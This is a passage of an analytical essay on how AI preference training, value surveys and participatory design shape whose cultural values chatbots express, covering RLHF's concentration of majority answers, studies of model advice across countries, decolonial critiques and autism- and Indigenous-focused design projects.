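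One test of whether a writing suggestion helps is whether people would still choose it if their own version were equally easy to get. Researchers could show an Indian writer two completions at once, one from the standard system and one from a system trained on that writer's past texts, each accepted with a single keystroke. If the writer picked the standard one, perhaps because the email was going to New York, the tool would be helping. If the writer switched to the personal one whenever it was available, the earlier drift toward the standard style would have come from convenience. A longer trial could remove the suggestions after some months and check whose style had changed, with both software and readers from the writers' own communities judging the results.

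Designers don't have to wait for that trial. They could offer an outline before a full draft, leave suggestions off until someone wants them, and ask who will read the message before choosing a tone. It is harder to decide who should have to use the tool. At the moment, the autistic employee softens the email, and the manager reads it without knowing it took any effort. The same software could just as well run on the manager's computer and explain that three blunt lines are a status report, not an insult.

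## Setting one group's values as the default

A writing tool that suggests Christmas affects what people write. People also ask chatbots whether to take a job in another city while their father is ill, or whether to marry the person their parents have chosen. Any useful reply balances the family's interests with those of the person asking. Companies set that balance when they train the system, often without discussing it, and it is then roughly the same for everyone who asks.

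### How 80% becomes nearly 100%

Alignment means making an AI system act on intended values and instructions, and much of it happens in preference training, when raters compare answers using a company's rules. Companies often outsource this work to countries such as Kenya, India and the Philippines, according to Zhang and Lu in *Beyond Preference Aggregation*. This does not necessarily bring in values from outside the West, because the raters must follow the company's guidelines. Varshney (2023), in *Decolonial AI Alignment*, reports that rating firms enforce these guidelines by measures such as withholding pay. A rater in Nairobi who thinks a son should stay with his father may therefore have to mark down an answer that says so.

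A program then combines the ratings by fitting a reward model, which gives every answer a score. It chooses the scores so that the difference between two of them predicts how raters split:

share preferring A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

Finally, the company trains the chatbot to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. A number usually written β sets the strength of the penalty. At the best possible balance between score and penalty, the chance of each answer is proportional to its chance in the starting model multiplied by exp(score/β).

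Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A woman asks whether to take a good job in another city while her father is ill. Answer A tells her to take the job and arrange care for him, and answer B tells her to stay. Of 100 raters, 80 prefer A and 20 prefer B. The reward model reproduces that split when A scores higher than B by ln(80/20) = ln 4, or about 1.39. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.25. After training, A is more likely than B by a factor of

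exp(1.39/0.25) = 4⁴ = 256,

so B appears about once in 257 answers. A fifth of the raters wanted it, and hardly any user will see it.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves that, in general, training raises each side's share of the raters to the power 1/β, where β is the strength of the penalty. If β were 1, B would appear in a fifth of answers. The paper puts the usual range of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the illustration understates the effect. At 0.1, B appears in about one answer in a million. With no penalty, the highest-scoring strategy is to give the top-rated answer every time (*From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, 2026).

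The calculation assumes that one reward model serves all the raters, that the chatbot has no information about who is asking, and that training continues until it reaches the best possible balance. Real training usually stops earlier, so minority answers probably fade less completely than the formula implies. The starting model matters too. If it had favoured B by nine to one, B would turn up in about 3% of answers. If it almost never produced B, the raters could do little to make B common. Even with β at 1 and 80% of raters preferring B, a model that initially gave A 99% of the time would end up giving B only about 4% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case preference collapse.

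Removing minority answers is sometimes right. In one widely used set of ratings, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that researchers attribute much of this to random error. In those cases, favouring the majority filters out mistakes. But mistakes and sincere minority views look the same in a vote count, unless the same people rate similar questions repeatedly or explain their choices.

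Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty into one part that keeps the model close to its starting point and another that preserves variety. One setting restores the raters' proportions, but a compromise setting worked better in their experiments because too much variety lowered the quality of the text. Restoring the proportions would also do little to help the woman in the illustration. If she belongs to the fifth who would want B, she still gets A four times out of five. Random variety is useful to someone who wants ten story ideas, but a person making one decision needs an answer that suits her.

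### Where models sit on the map of values

Most tests of models' cultural values use the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world about family, religion and politics since the 1980s. Researchers use ten of its questions, on subjects such as trust, God, abortion and national pride, to place countries on a map. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the map's two axes, one running from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival values, which stress security, to self-expression values, which stress personal autonomy. In 2024 Yan Tao and colleagues put the same ten questions to five OpenAI models, plotted the models among the countries, and found them closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

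Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the test with 12 models, most of them small, from the United States, Europe and China, including one built for Arabic speakers. The ten that answered enough questions, including the Chinese models, all landed in the self-expression half of the map, but the researchers asked everything in English.

Nguyen and Ahmad focus more on how far such positions can be trusted. They put each question in 30 ways, changing the tone of the instructions and the identity they gave the model ("an average human being", for example), and repeated it without changes. In 42% of the combinations of model and question, this variation was larger than the spread between models. A change of tone alone moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on whether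 homosexuality is justifiable in 25 of 29 rewordings. The Arabic model would not answer about national pride, and Meta's Llama 3.1 would not answer about homosexuality or abortion, so neither has a position.

These doubts seriously weaken claims that one model is more Swedish than another. They matter less for the finding that models lean the same way, because random noise would have scattered the models across both halves. A bigger worry is that a chatbot's survey answers may be a poor guide to what it says to someone with a problem.

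Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, studied something closer to ordinary use. They wrote 60 everyday requests, such as asking for help with a loss, and prepared answers that expressed different values. One answer might be based on the person's faith and another on the idea that healing takes time. They asked nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose the answers they liked. Opinions varied widely within every country. But when 21 models wrote their own answers in English, nearly all were secular and favoured self-expression, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences. Models leaned less that way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some moved toward traditional values in Hindi.

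This sameness also limits what models can learn from ratings. Raters usually choose among no more than four answers, which the models usually produce themselves. In 60–80% of cases, four answers from one model did not include a traditional one or one that stressed survival. A rater who wanted a religious reply then picked the least bad secular one, and the company recorded that choice as a preference.

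Telling the model where the user lives makes little difference. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 101 survey questions, for 13 pairings of country and language. It measured how far each model's answers were from those of people in that country, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

| Model | English question, no country | User states their country | Model predicts how a person there would answer |
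|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

No model could reach 0, because a model gives one answer and a country's people give many. Three of the four came closer when predicting local opinion than when talking to a local user, so these models can represent other values reasonably well but do not adopt them by default. This does not settle whether they should, because a user who mentions living in Jordan may not agree with most Jordanians.

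The default could do the most harm when people ask AI for advice. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten dilemmas from users in ten countries, including arranged marriage and a career that clashes with the parents' wishes. Two other AI models scored each reply from 1 (favouring the group) to 5 (favouring the individual), and the study compared these scores with survey results from the user's country. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local opinion, and the gap reached 1.85 in Nigeria. In Japan, the advice assumed more devotion to the group than Japanese people report. On whether to challenge a manager, the models advised more deference than the surveys would suggest.

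The size of these gaps is uncertain. The two AI judges agreed only moderately, and a score of 3 for advice may not mean the same as a 3 on a rescaled survey question about divorce. Germany also had a gap, of 0.68, which suggests either that the advice is more individualist than ordinary Germans are or that the scales do not match. The differences between countries are more convincing than the average gap, because any mismatch in the scales would affect every country.

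Under the four conditions for pressure to assimilate, the most interesting result is how similar the models are. People can leave a chatbot more easily than they could leave a residential school, but if 21 models share a default, switching between them changes little. Building an alternative is generally hardest for the countries furthest from the default. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) observes that these countries generally have the least preference data, computing power and access to suppliers to correct the default.

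### Alignment debt

People can still get good use out of a chatbot that wasn't designed with their values or circumstances in mind, but it takes extra work. In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) use the title phrase for the burden on users when a system does not fit their culture, language, infrastructure or need for reliable information. They surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria and could classify the complaints of 385 of them.

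| Type of debt | Share of users | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural and linguistic | 51.9% | It misunderstands my accent or lacks cultural awareness |
| Infrastructural | 43.1% | It needs a stronger signal or loads slowly |
| Epistemic | 33.8% | It gives wrong answers or no sources |
| Interaction | 14.0% | I struggle to write prompts it can use |

Most users (84.6%) checked answers elsewhere, usually on Google. Users with epistemic debt were more likely to check than the rest (91.5% against 80.8%). Users with poor connections were slightly less likely to, though that difference could be chance. A real difference would make sense, because checking a doubtful answer relies on the same weak connection that made the chatbot slow.

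Every classified user had some debt because the method counted any listed complaint as debt and left out people with none. There was no comparison group, and American users also complain of wrong answers. Some complaints, such as slow loading, have little to do with values, but 21.2% of respondents complained about cultural awareness and 8.5% found the tone judgemental or biased. Respondents volunteered through social media, and 95% were under 35. Oyemike and colleagues reasonably suspect that older and poorer users have a harder time. The study's best contribution is its attention to who does the work of making a system fit, which testing the model alone cannot measure. Oyemike and colleagues suggest that governments buying AI for schools or clinics ask suppliers to estimate that work.

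Training on majority preferences may also affect how models portray minorities. Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*, gave ten small, openly available models sentences from Reddit discussions about autism. They asked each model to rewrite every sentence twice, once as an autistic person talking to other autistic people and once as a neurotypical person talking to other neurotypical people. Many models produced nearly the same text both times. One returned only a heading for the autistic version, and another returned an introduction without the rewrite.

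Rizvi and colleagues blame safety training, which they say teaches models the majority's idea of acceptable language. Their evidence for this is weak. They did not compare the same model before and after such training. The autistic versions kept slightly fewer of the original words, a difference of only 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1. The instructions also told the models to save their work in a spreadsheet, which may have caused some of the odd output. The model that invented stereotyped material was one whose developer had removed its restrictions, so weaker safety training did not prevent stereotyping.

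The comparison with two autistic readers is more persuasive, though it covers only 15 sentences. In one of them, someone asked whether "autism speak" used to be good. The readers recognised a question about Autism Speaks, an American charity that many autistic people distrust, but one model interpreted it as a question about how autistic people talk. Preference ratings from people who have never heard of the charity would not correct that mistake.

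### The case against one set of values

Varshney, a researcher at IBM, argues that alignment itself can be colonial when a company treats its own ethics as universally correct and leaves no room for any other. He calls this moral absolutism and compares it with the way colonial rulers changed the beliefs of the peoples they ruled. Companies say their models should be helpful, harmless and honest, and he asks whom they should help and in what way they should be honest.

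Varshney's alternative comes from Hindu moral thought, which distinguishes duties that everyone shares, such as telling the truth and not harming others, from duties that depend on a person's situation. A soldier, for example, may believe in not harming others and still have to fight. Varshney wants developers to be free to retune a model for the people who will use it. He also wants the values to come from those people, in whatever form they express them, including stories, and the tools to be ones they can afford. One of his examples is UlizaLlama, which Jacaranda Health made for East Africa by training Meta's Llama 2 further on Swahili text, so that it could answer questions about health and farming.

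Much of this resembles colonial rule, but the actual connection is clearer in the dominance of English text than in a rater's guidelines. The remedy also moves power from the company to whoever retunes the model, which may be a local firm or ministry with its own idea of what the community believes. Varshney is aware of the danger. He discusses the objection that Hindu society has oppressed Dalits, the groups below the caste hierarchy, and replies that the tradition can shed caste and keep its habit of argument. He also notes that Hindu nationalists have borrowed decolonial language to justify attacks on Muslims. His argument is weakest where he dismisses safety controls as paternalistic. He wrote when models were far less capable, and a developer who can remove a company's views on marriage from a model can usually also remove the model's refusal to help with a weapon.

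Zhang and Lu object to adding up preferences at all, because people form their preferences under unequal conditions and the total reflects that inequality. They are just as critical of reformers who treat "Global South users" or "Indigenous communities" as uniform blocs, since a well-paid programmer and a content moderator in the same city may have very different experiences with AI. They would give more authority to people exposed to AI's harms, consider people's position in the system instead of their ethnic or national label, and build solidarity among those who share risks.

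This is a useful correction, but it answers a different question from the one about the ill father. A moderator in Nairobi who reads violent text for low pay has a strong claim to a say in working conditions, and perhaps in how the company uses the ratings. But reading that text gives the moderator no special knowledge of what daughters owe their fathers. Zhang and Lu describe their proposal as a critical lens more than a blueprint, so they leave open who would decide such questions.

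Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, draws on anthropology to question the assumptions that researchers can infer values from behaviour, that the resulting numbers capture what matters, and that a precisely defined value makes a good target. Her main example is the Balinese cockfight, as described by the American anthropologist Clifford Geertz. Men bet large sums at even odds on birds that are clearly outmatched. An observer who recorded only the bets would think them foolish, but the men bet to show loyalty and save face. She calls alignment based on such surface signals "thin", and wants a "thick" alignment that accounts for what actions mean to the people involved. In the illustration, a rater who clicks A might admire independence or might assume that the father has other children nearby, and the reward model would treat the two clicks alike.

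Her warning about targets draws on eighteenth-century German foresters, who planted trees in even rows to maximise timber. This worked well until the soil declined and storms and disease killed the trees. She also admits that anthropology developed largely in the service of colonial administrators. Fieldwork takes years, and she does not explain what companies should do in the meantime. A company that declined to optimise for anyone's preferences would still release a model with default values, inherited from whatever text it had collected.

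### Whom a local default would serve

Few of these critics reject universal values altogether. Varshney keeps shared duties, and Zhang and Lu assume that exploitation is wrong everywhere. The dispute is therefore about which values should count as universal and how many questions they settle.

Jeripity Venkata's results show why matching a model to local values is hard. The models departed furthest from local opinion on women's careers after marriage and on arranged marriage. Suppose a woman in India writes that her in-laws want her to give up her job. If the chatbot encourages her to keep it, the audit counts the reply as misaligned with Indian values. But the survey average combines views like hers with views like her in-laws', and a system adjusted to match it would side with them. Zhang and colleagues found that preferences varied widely within each of the five countries they studied,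 so a system matched to national averages would side against many other users too.

Individualist advice can also fail her by ignoring the housing, money or contact with her children that she could lose in a quarrel with the family. A chatbot could understand her situation better, without adopting the majority's verdict, by asking who else lives in the house, which laws cover her wages, and what she wants. Much of what critics call cultural alignment may consist of this sort of local knowledge.

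Tailoring by culture also produces stereotypes. In the advice study, Japanese users got advice based on an outdated, textbook image of Japan, and Wohn and colleagues found that models often told autistic users to stay at home. Schmer-Galunder notes that Google suspended an image generator in 2024 after hidden instructions to show diverse people led it to produce racially diverse Nazi soldiers.

Companies can fairly answer demands for neutrality by saying that no default is neutral. A chatbot that lists the arguments for and against arranged marriage treats the question as open, which many people on both sides would deny. But this does not make all defaults equally good. We can still ask how many people a default suits, how much it disadvantages the others, and how easily they can change it.

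### Pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that serve people with different and conflicting values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three forms of it. A model can present the range of reasonable views, take on a requested perspective, or give answers in the same proportions as a given population would. Other researchers add personalisation to each user and rules for collective choice drawn from voting theory.

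| Form | What the woman with the ill father would get | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Range of views | The case for going and the case for staying, in one reply | Somebody decides which views are reasonable |
| Chosen perspective | Advice from within a tradition that she names | She has to ask, and may get a caricature |
| Population proportions | One answer drawn at random, weighted by how many people hold it | It may be the answer that suits her least |
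| Personalisation | Advice based on what she has said about herself | The company has to keep information about her |
| Collective choice | An answer that follows rules settled by a vote or a panel | A permanent minority can keep losing |

The system would probably serve her best by offering a range of views and then asking about her own, so that she can say what matters to her without the system guessing from her name or country. Matching the share of people who hold each view makes more sense when a researcher uses a model to simulate public opinion. Collective choice suits decisions that have to be the same for everyone, such as what the system should refuse to do.

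The rule for combining votes also matters. In 2024 Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed estimating a separate reward for each group of raters, then training the model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. In the illustration, this would favour a third answer that both groups could accept, perhaps to ask the new employer for six months' remote work. The method works only if the company can identify the groups, so the problem of labels arises again.

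All of these forms depend on learning what different people want, which requires offering raters a real choice. Zhang and colleagues improved that choice simply by asking one model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values, without saying which values. The share of sets containing a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share containing a survival-oriented one rose from 30% to 53%. Models trained on these sets learned minority preferences much better than models trained on answers from 21 different systems. The researchers used the method to collect more than 233,000 comparisons from people in the five countries and released them publicly.

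### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, the most basic of which is faithfulness to what people intend. Within limits that OpenAI sets, its models should serve what the person values and normally treat the person's instructions as the best evidence of that. Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, its Claude models should also help people on their own terms. The constitution covers cultural difference in more detail. Where feasible, Claude should act in ways that people from many traditions could reasonably accept, take seriously those who would object, and avoid flattening the world's diversity. An earlier version drew on the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Varshney criticises as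 another example of moral universalism.

The two approaches would often lead to the same reply. The woman in India should get help with what she wants under either document, whatever most Indians think. The approaches might differ if her husband asked for a message persuading her to resign. OpenAI's text starts from what he intends and then weighs harm and care, which are also among its five values. Anthropic's text explicitly includes the people who would object, such as her. In practice, both models would probably write a polite message and suggest that he ask her what she thinks.

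Starting from what each user wants is closer to one end of the survey map than the other. Someone who believes families should make such decisions together might say that a chatbot that asks "what do you want?" has already taken a side. This is a real limit of both documents. But a system that answered to the family instead would need some way to tell who speaks for it, while the person typing is at least present.

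The documents describe what the companies intend, so only tests can show how the models behave. The models in the advice study came out before the new Model Spec, and a researcher could now put the same ten dilemmas to newer ones. It would also be worth asking people in Lagos or Lucknow who had faced the same choice which reply would have helped, instead of comparing the replies with a national average.

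## Whether taking part in design is enough

If a company asked people in Lagos which chatbot reply had helped them, it would give them a small part in the chatbot's design. Many critics want affected people to have a much larger part. A real say should ease the pressure to assimilate, since having little say is one of the four conditions for it, but people can work on a project for months without being able to change its purpose. For example, autistic college students have helped design a video game that teaches autistic young people to recognise emotions, which was also a purpose of the Stanford glasses.

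### Who sets the problem and who can stop the work

Participatory design, in which the people affected take part in the decisions, developed in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when trade unions wanted a say over the computers arriving in their members' workplaces. Large American companies adopted it at about the same time for office technology. According to *Power to the People?* (2022), the companies wanted better products at lower cost, and participation did not have to benefit the workers. A workshop can look the same in either case, so it is more useful to ask who can define the problem and who can stop the work.

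| Level | Who sets the problem | Who can stop the work | Example: an eye-contact trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being consulted | The company | The company | Autistic adults comment on a prototype, and the company decides what to change |
| Sharing decisions | The company and the group together | Either side, if the group has a veto | They agree to measure how tired a child is after school instead of eye contact |
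| Leading | The group | The group, though a funder can withdraw the money | Autistic people decide to build something for teachers and hire the engineers |
| Refusing | The company, but the group rejects its definition | The group, if it has enough legal or practical power | Autistic people decline to help and ask the company to drop the project |

The American planner Sherry Arnstein drew a ladder of citizen participation in 1969, with manipulation at the bottom and citizen control at the top. Delgado and colleagues proposed four levels for AI in 2023: consult, include, collaborate and own. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025) applies these levels to 59 studies that used imagined futures to explore technology, and finds that consultation was the most common, with 21 studies. *Participatory AI* (2025) cites a review which found that most participatory AI work informs or consults people.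 Neither scale has a level for refusal, although a group that turns a project down may affect it more than one that helps to run it.

Consultation can still be useful. A company that learns from a focus group that its speech recogniser mishears "tes'" can fix the error, and most speakers would rather have the fix than a seat on a committee. Consultation becomes a problem when a company presents it as a share in decision-making.

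### Participation as cover

Sloane and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this "participation-washing". They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Participation is work when a company trains a model on what people have written or clicked, often without their consent or pay. Consultation may be a single focus group. Participation as justice is a long relationship in which a community helps decide whether to build a system at all. Sloane and colleagues think this fits badly with an industry that wants products to work anywhere, because good participation depends on the place and the people. They also propose a database of participation failures from many fields for designers to learn from.

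It is hard to prove that a company consulted people for show, since it may have listened sincerely and then run out of money. *The urban right to AI* (2026) describes a pattern that is easier to check, in which organisations accept some suggestions but keep control of the agenda and ownership. It recommends that cities involve residents when commissioning and buying a system, not just after it is running. *Voices in the Loop* (2026), a map of participatory AI projects, leaves out user testing that had no influence on decisions. Companies could make such checks easier by publishing what they changed or abandoned at participants' request.

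Hiring designers from the affected group has a similar weakness. In *Just Design*, Parvin (2023) observes that diversity efforts often fail because the dominant values of the industry stay the same. A Deaf engineer who joins a company that makes sign-language gloves can improve the gloves, but may not be able to question whether the company should make them.

### Leading the work

Victor Udoewa, a Nigerian American designer who was working at NASA, argues in *An introduction to radical participatory design* (2022) that most participatory design is itself colonial. Udoewa objects to designers "empowering" people. A designer who invites people in also chooses whom to invite, when and for how long, so the invitation confirms that the designer holds the power. The people invited then expect more than they would from an ordinary project, and are more disappointed.

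Udoewa classifies projects by who starts them, who takes part and who leads. He does not count interviews or prototype tests as taking part, because they treat people as research subjects. Inviting people to every workshop is not enough if the designers then meet without them to decide what the results mean and what to do next, since much of the designing happens in those meetings. In radical participatory design, community members take part in all of this work and outnumber the professionals. They also keep control of the results and the story people tell about them. An outside organisation can start such a project but must then give up its power over it.

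In one of Udoewa's own projects, he and a group of students redesigned an international service-learning programme, but the non-profit organisation refused to carry out their design. Although the students had led the work, the organisation still controlled the programme. Community review boards have the opposite weakness. Udoewa says they can block a harmful plan, but professionals still write the plans.

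Udoewa's test is demanding, and few paid projects would pass it. Meeting it also takes a lot of time from people who have jobs and children. He replies that the work should go at the community's pace, and that only the community should decide when something is urgent. His evidence is his own experience, and he doesn't compare his approach with other methods. The word "colonial" is also too broad here. Udoewa defines colonialism as imposing one people's will on another and using their resources for the imposer's benefit. A company that keeps control of a focus group has not necessarily done either, so it is more convincing to say that the designers kept control.

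In *Design Justice* (2020), the American scholar and designer Sasha Costanza-Chock asks how design distributes benefits and burdens between groups. One example is the airport body scanner, where an officer presses a button for male or female and the machine flags whatever does not match. Costanza-Chock, who is trans, can expect a search whichever button the officer presses. Recruiting trans testers might remove the false alarms, but design justice also calls for community leadership and ownership. A community with that much control could ask whether the scanner needs to sort people by sex. However, every passenger has a stake in airport security, so the people a machine burdens most cannot be the only ones who decide. They should probably have the most say over how to share the burden, and less say over how much security there should be.

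### Eleven projects with autistic adults

Maye and Brodersen Hansen (2025), in *Involvement of Autistic Adults in the Participatory Design of Technology*, looked for projects in which autistic adults helped design technology. Their search for research from 2010 to May 2023 returned 4,499 papers, and 484 remained after they removed irrelevant papers and those about children. Only 11 projects, described in 18 papers, gave enough detail about the design process to analyse.

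In ten of the eleven projects, researchers had set a goal or topic in advance. The exception was ASCmeI.T, an app on which autistic people or their carers recorded short videos proposing technology they would like. It collected over 30 videos, but it is unclear how much say the contributors had in what happened to their ideas.

Some participants still changed the direction of the work. The AccessASD team had planned to reduce social barriers, but after a discussion with autistic people it turned to anxiety, which led to an app for managing it. The SocialMirror researchers spent three months with a social group of autistic adults, but then took the core requirements from interviews with caregivers. At least four of the teams included autistic researchers. Participants seldom helped choose the methods, and several projects required a formal diagnosis, which excludes people who identify as autistic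 without one.

The most important gap is in AI for diagnosis, on which Maye and Brodersen Hansen found no participatory research. AI was the most common technology in the keywords of the 484 papers, and many of those papers were about diagnosing autism. Bennett and Keyes criticise diagnostic AI for weakening patients' standing to describe themselves.

The review depends on what researchers chose to publish, and some teams may have involved people well without describing it. It also does not compare these products with ones designed without autistic people.

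### "Decolonial AI"

*Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020), the best-known attempt to bring decolonial thought into AI research, uses Quijano's idea of coloniality to connect harms that researchers usually study separately. The paper came partly from inside the industry. Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Marie-Therese Png at Oxford.

| Kind of harm | Where they find it | One of their cases |
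|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic oppression: automated systems extend one group's subordination to another | Decision systems in policing, welfare and hiring | Hate-speech detectors that label Black and queer ways of speaking as toxic |
| Algorithmic exploitation: the industry takes unfair advantage of people, often already marginalised ones | Low-paid data labelling, and the testing of unfinished systems | Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, tried out its tools on elections in Nigeria and Kenya |
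| Algorithmic dispossession: rules concentrate power, assets or rights in a few hands | International AI policy, and AI for development | India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a 2019 G20 declaration on data flows that they thought neglected their interests |

Mohamed and colleagues say that Cambridge Analytica chose Kenya and Nigeria partly because their data-protection laws were weaker than Britain's. They call this "ethics dumping", the export of research that would be unacceptable at home. Both countries are former British colonies, so a connection with colonial rule is plausible, but a company looking for weak laws would also go to countries that Britain never ruled. Proving the connection would require evidence that colonial rule helps explain why those laws were weak.

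The paper proposes three tactics. Another of its cases, software to predict which children in New Zealand were at risk of abuse, can illustrate what each would change. Mohamed and colleagues object that the government initially targeted Māori, who have long experienced institutional racism.

The tactic closest to ordinary engineering is critical technical practice, a term from the American AI researcher Philip Agre. Engineers keep building while questioning the assumptions in what they build. With the child-welfare software, they would ask what the score predicts. If the training data recorded abuse that officials had confirmed, it would also reflect which families officials were watching. The engineers might then choose something else to predict, or conclude that the data could not support a fair score.

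Reverse tutelage means that people with power learn from people without it. Mohamed and colleagues take the idea from histories of empire, in which colonised people's resistance changed opinion in the ruling country. They suggest that this learning can happen through dialogue, shared design and documentation, such as published notes on what a dataset leaves out. Māori families could tell the engineers that, by custom, relatives often raise a child, which software might mistake for abandonment. In an example from the paper, users affected by a system that scored comments for toxicity exposed its faults, and its makers improved later versions.

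Finally, they want new political and "affective" communities, meaning ties of solidarity between the people who build a system and the people who live with it. They point to groups such as Data for Black Lives and the Deep Learning Indaba, a gathering of African AI researchers. In the child-welfare project, families would need an organisation strong enough to contest a score, reverse a decision or have the software withdrawn.

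This last tactic would shift the most power, but Mohamed and colleagues explain it least. They discuss friendship and political love, but not how a laboratory that answers to shareholders would let outsiders halt a product. The other two tactics are easier to adopt, but a company could do both and still release much the same system with better documentation. Mohamed and colleagues do acknowledge other dangers, including dividing the world into "West and the rest", speaking for the oppressed, and "predatory inclusion", which brings people into a system that harms them.

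Later work has mostly developed the theory, as Mollema does with disenclosure and Varshney with alignment. Mollema also cites a *Decolonial AI Manyfesto* (2023), a statement by a group that includes Angie Abdilla, an organiser of the Indigenous Protocol and AI workshops. *The Centers and Margins of Modeling Humans in Well-being Technologies* (2025) uses critical technical practice to question how such technologies model people. Designers would learn more from a company that tried all three tactics on one product and reported what changed than from another framework.

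### Training the other person

*NeuroBridge*, built at Tufts University in Massachusetts, has neurotypical people do the practising. The user picks a topic and chats with an AI character who is direct and takes words literally. For each message the user types, the program offers three rewordings, two of which could cause a misunderstanding. If the user sends one that begins "Is there a way to...", the character asks whether they want a yes-or-no answer or a method. The program then explains the two readings and suggests a clearer version. Other exchanges involve figures of speech, ambiguous emojis and replies that sound unintentionally blunt.

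Three autistic students reviewed the program in three one-hour meetings. They recommended that the character ask which of two meanings the user intended instead of assuming one. The developers also left the word "autism" out of their instructions to the language models to avoid triggering the models' stereotypes.

Twelve neurotypical people tried the program for about 90 minutes each, including interviews. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave an average of 5.8 to the statement that it helped them recognise differences in communication, and 6.4 to the view that autism is a social difference others need to understand. The researchers did not measure their views beforehand, so some may have held them already. They also gave an average of 5.3 to the statement that social-skills training can benefit autistic people. One participant thought the character's comprehension was "a bit below average",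 and others were puzzled when the program treated an ordinary reply as rude. Most believed the portrayal was accurate, so flaws in the character could easily give them false beliefs about autistic people. The sessions also cannot show whether they later treated autistic colleagues differently.

### A chatbot with a rule against masking

*ATTUNE* (Muniganti, Doctor and colleagues, 2026) adapts the chatbot to the user instead. Each user profile has seven settings, rated from 1 to 5, for things such as how literal the language should be, how long the answers are and whether the chatbot may give commands. A program turns these settings into written instructions, such as an instruction to avoid idioms. A fixed rule also forbids the chatbot from recommending eye contact or small talk as social strategies, treating passing as neurotypical as a goal, or suggesting that someone suppress stimming (repetitive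 movements, such as rocking, that help many autistic people regulate their emotions). The researchers then trained a small open model, Gemma 4, on 1,447 examples based largely on posts from autism forums.

Muniganti and colleagues compared four versions of their system on ten situations and four invented profiles, producing 160 answers. With no profile, the answers contained five terms associated with masking. Adding the profile left one, and adding the rule removed it, so the test gives little evidence of the rule's effect. Another AI model scored the answers from 1 to 5. Clarity rose from 3.05 with no profile to 3.52 in the final system, while helpfulness fell from 4.29 to 3.29. Muniganti and colleagues argue that a short answer can be better for someone who is easily overwhelmed. But when an invented user asked about accommodation rights at work, the answer was two sentences that named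 the Equality Act 2010 and said the user could ask for reasonable adjustments. Someone in a dispute with an employer would need more, and the researchers suggest adding detail that users can expand.

No autistic person rated the answers, and Muniganti and colleagues say their study's most significant limitation is that they did not design the profile with autistic adults. This matters because the rule applies under every setting, so an autistic person who wants to rehearse small talk before an interview cannot turn it off. Outsiders have again decided how autistic people should behave, though with kinder intentions. Autistic co-designers might have made the rule a default that each person could change.

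### Indigenous Protocol and AI

The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group's *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020) starts from a community's obligations rather than from a product. It came out of 20 months of discussion and two workshops in 2019 among people from New Zealand, Australia, North America and the Pacific, according to Davidson (2020). The University of Oregon's *Indigenous Protocol and AI* explains that "protocol" here means guidance for beginning, keeping up and changing relationships with people, other living beings or things usually considered inanimate. An AI system could be one of those things.

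Under the guidelines, designers should start with a particular place and community, answer to that community, and consider the whole life of a machine, including where its minerals come from. In one contribution, the Lakota artist Suzanne Kite compares building a computing device with building a sweat lodge. Another describes a prototype app, Hua Kiʻi, that gives the Hawaiian names of objects seen through a phone's camera. If such an app relies on an image recogniser trained on English labels, it will sort objects into English categories and then translate the names, so a community that wanted its own categories would have to collect and label its own pictures.

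The paper also contains essays, artworks and poetry, and the Canadian Centre for Architecture describes it as a collection of heterogeneous texts rather than a unified statement. This is a sensible way to write on behalf of many peoples, but it does not give engineers a specification.

The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group reports that the workshops led to a successor research programme, Abundant Intelligences. Jason Edward Lewis, who edited the position paper, leads it with the Māori scholar Hēmi Whaanga. Research groups in several countries are trying to develop AI from Indigenous knowledge systems, instead of adapting an existing system afterwards, as is usual. The programme began in 2023 with six years of Canadian funding, so it is too early to judge whether its systems will work differently.

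### Who speaks for a group that disagrees?

NeuroBridge's advisers were three students at one American university, and other autistic people might have objected to its literal-minded character. Udoewa suggests that designers recruit a few community members, who then decide who else is needed until the team reflects the community. This takes the choice away from the designers, but people tend to recommend others they get on with, so anyone who has quarrelled with the first recruits may never hear about the project.

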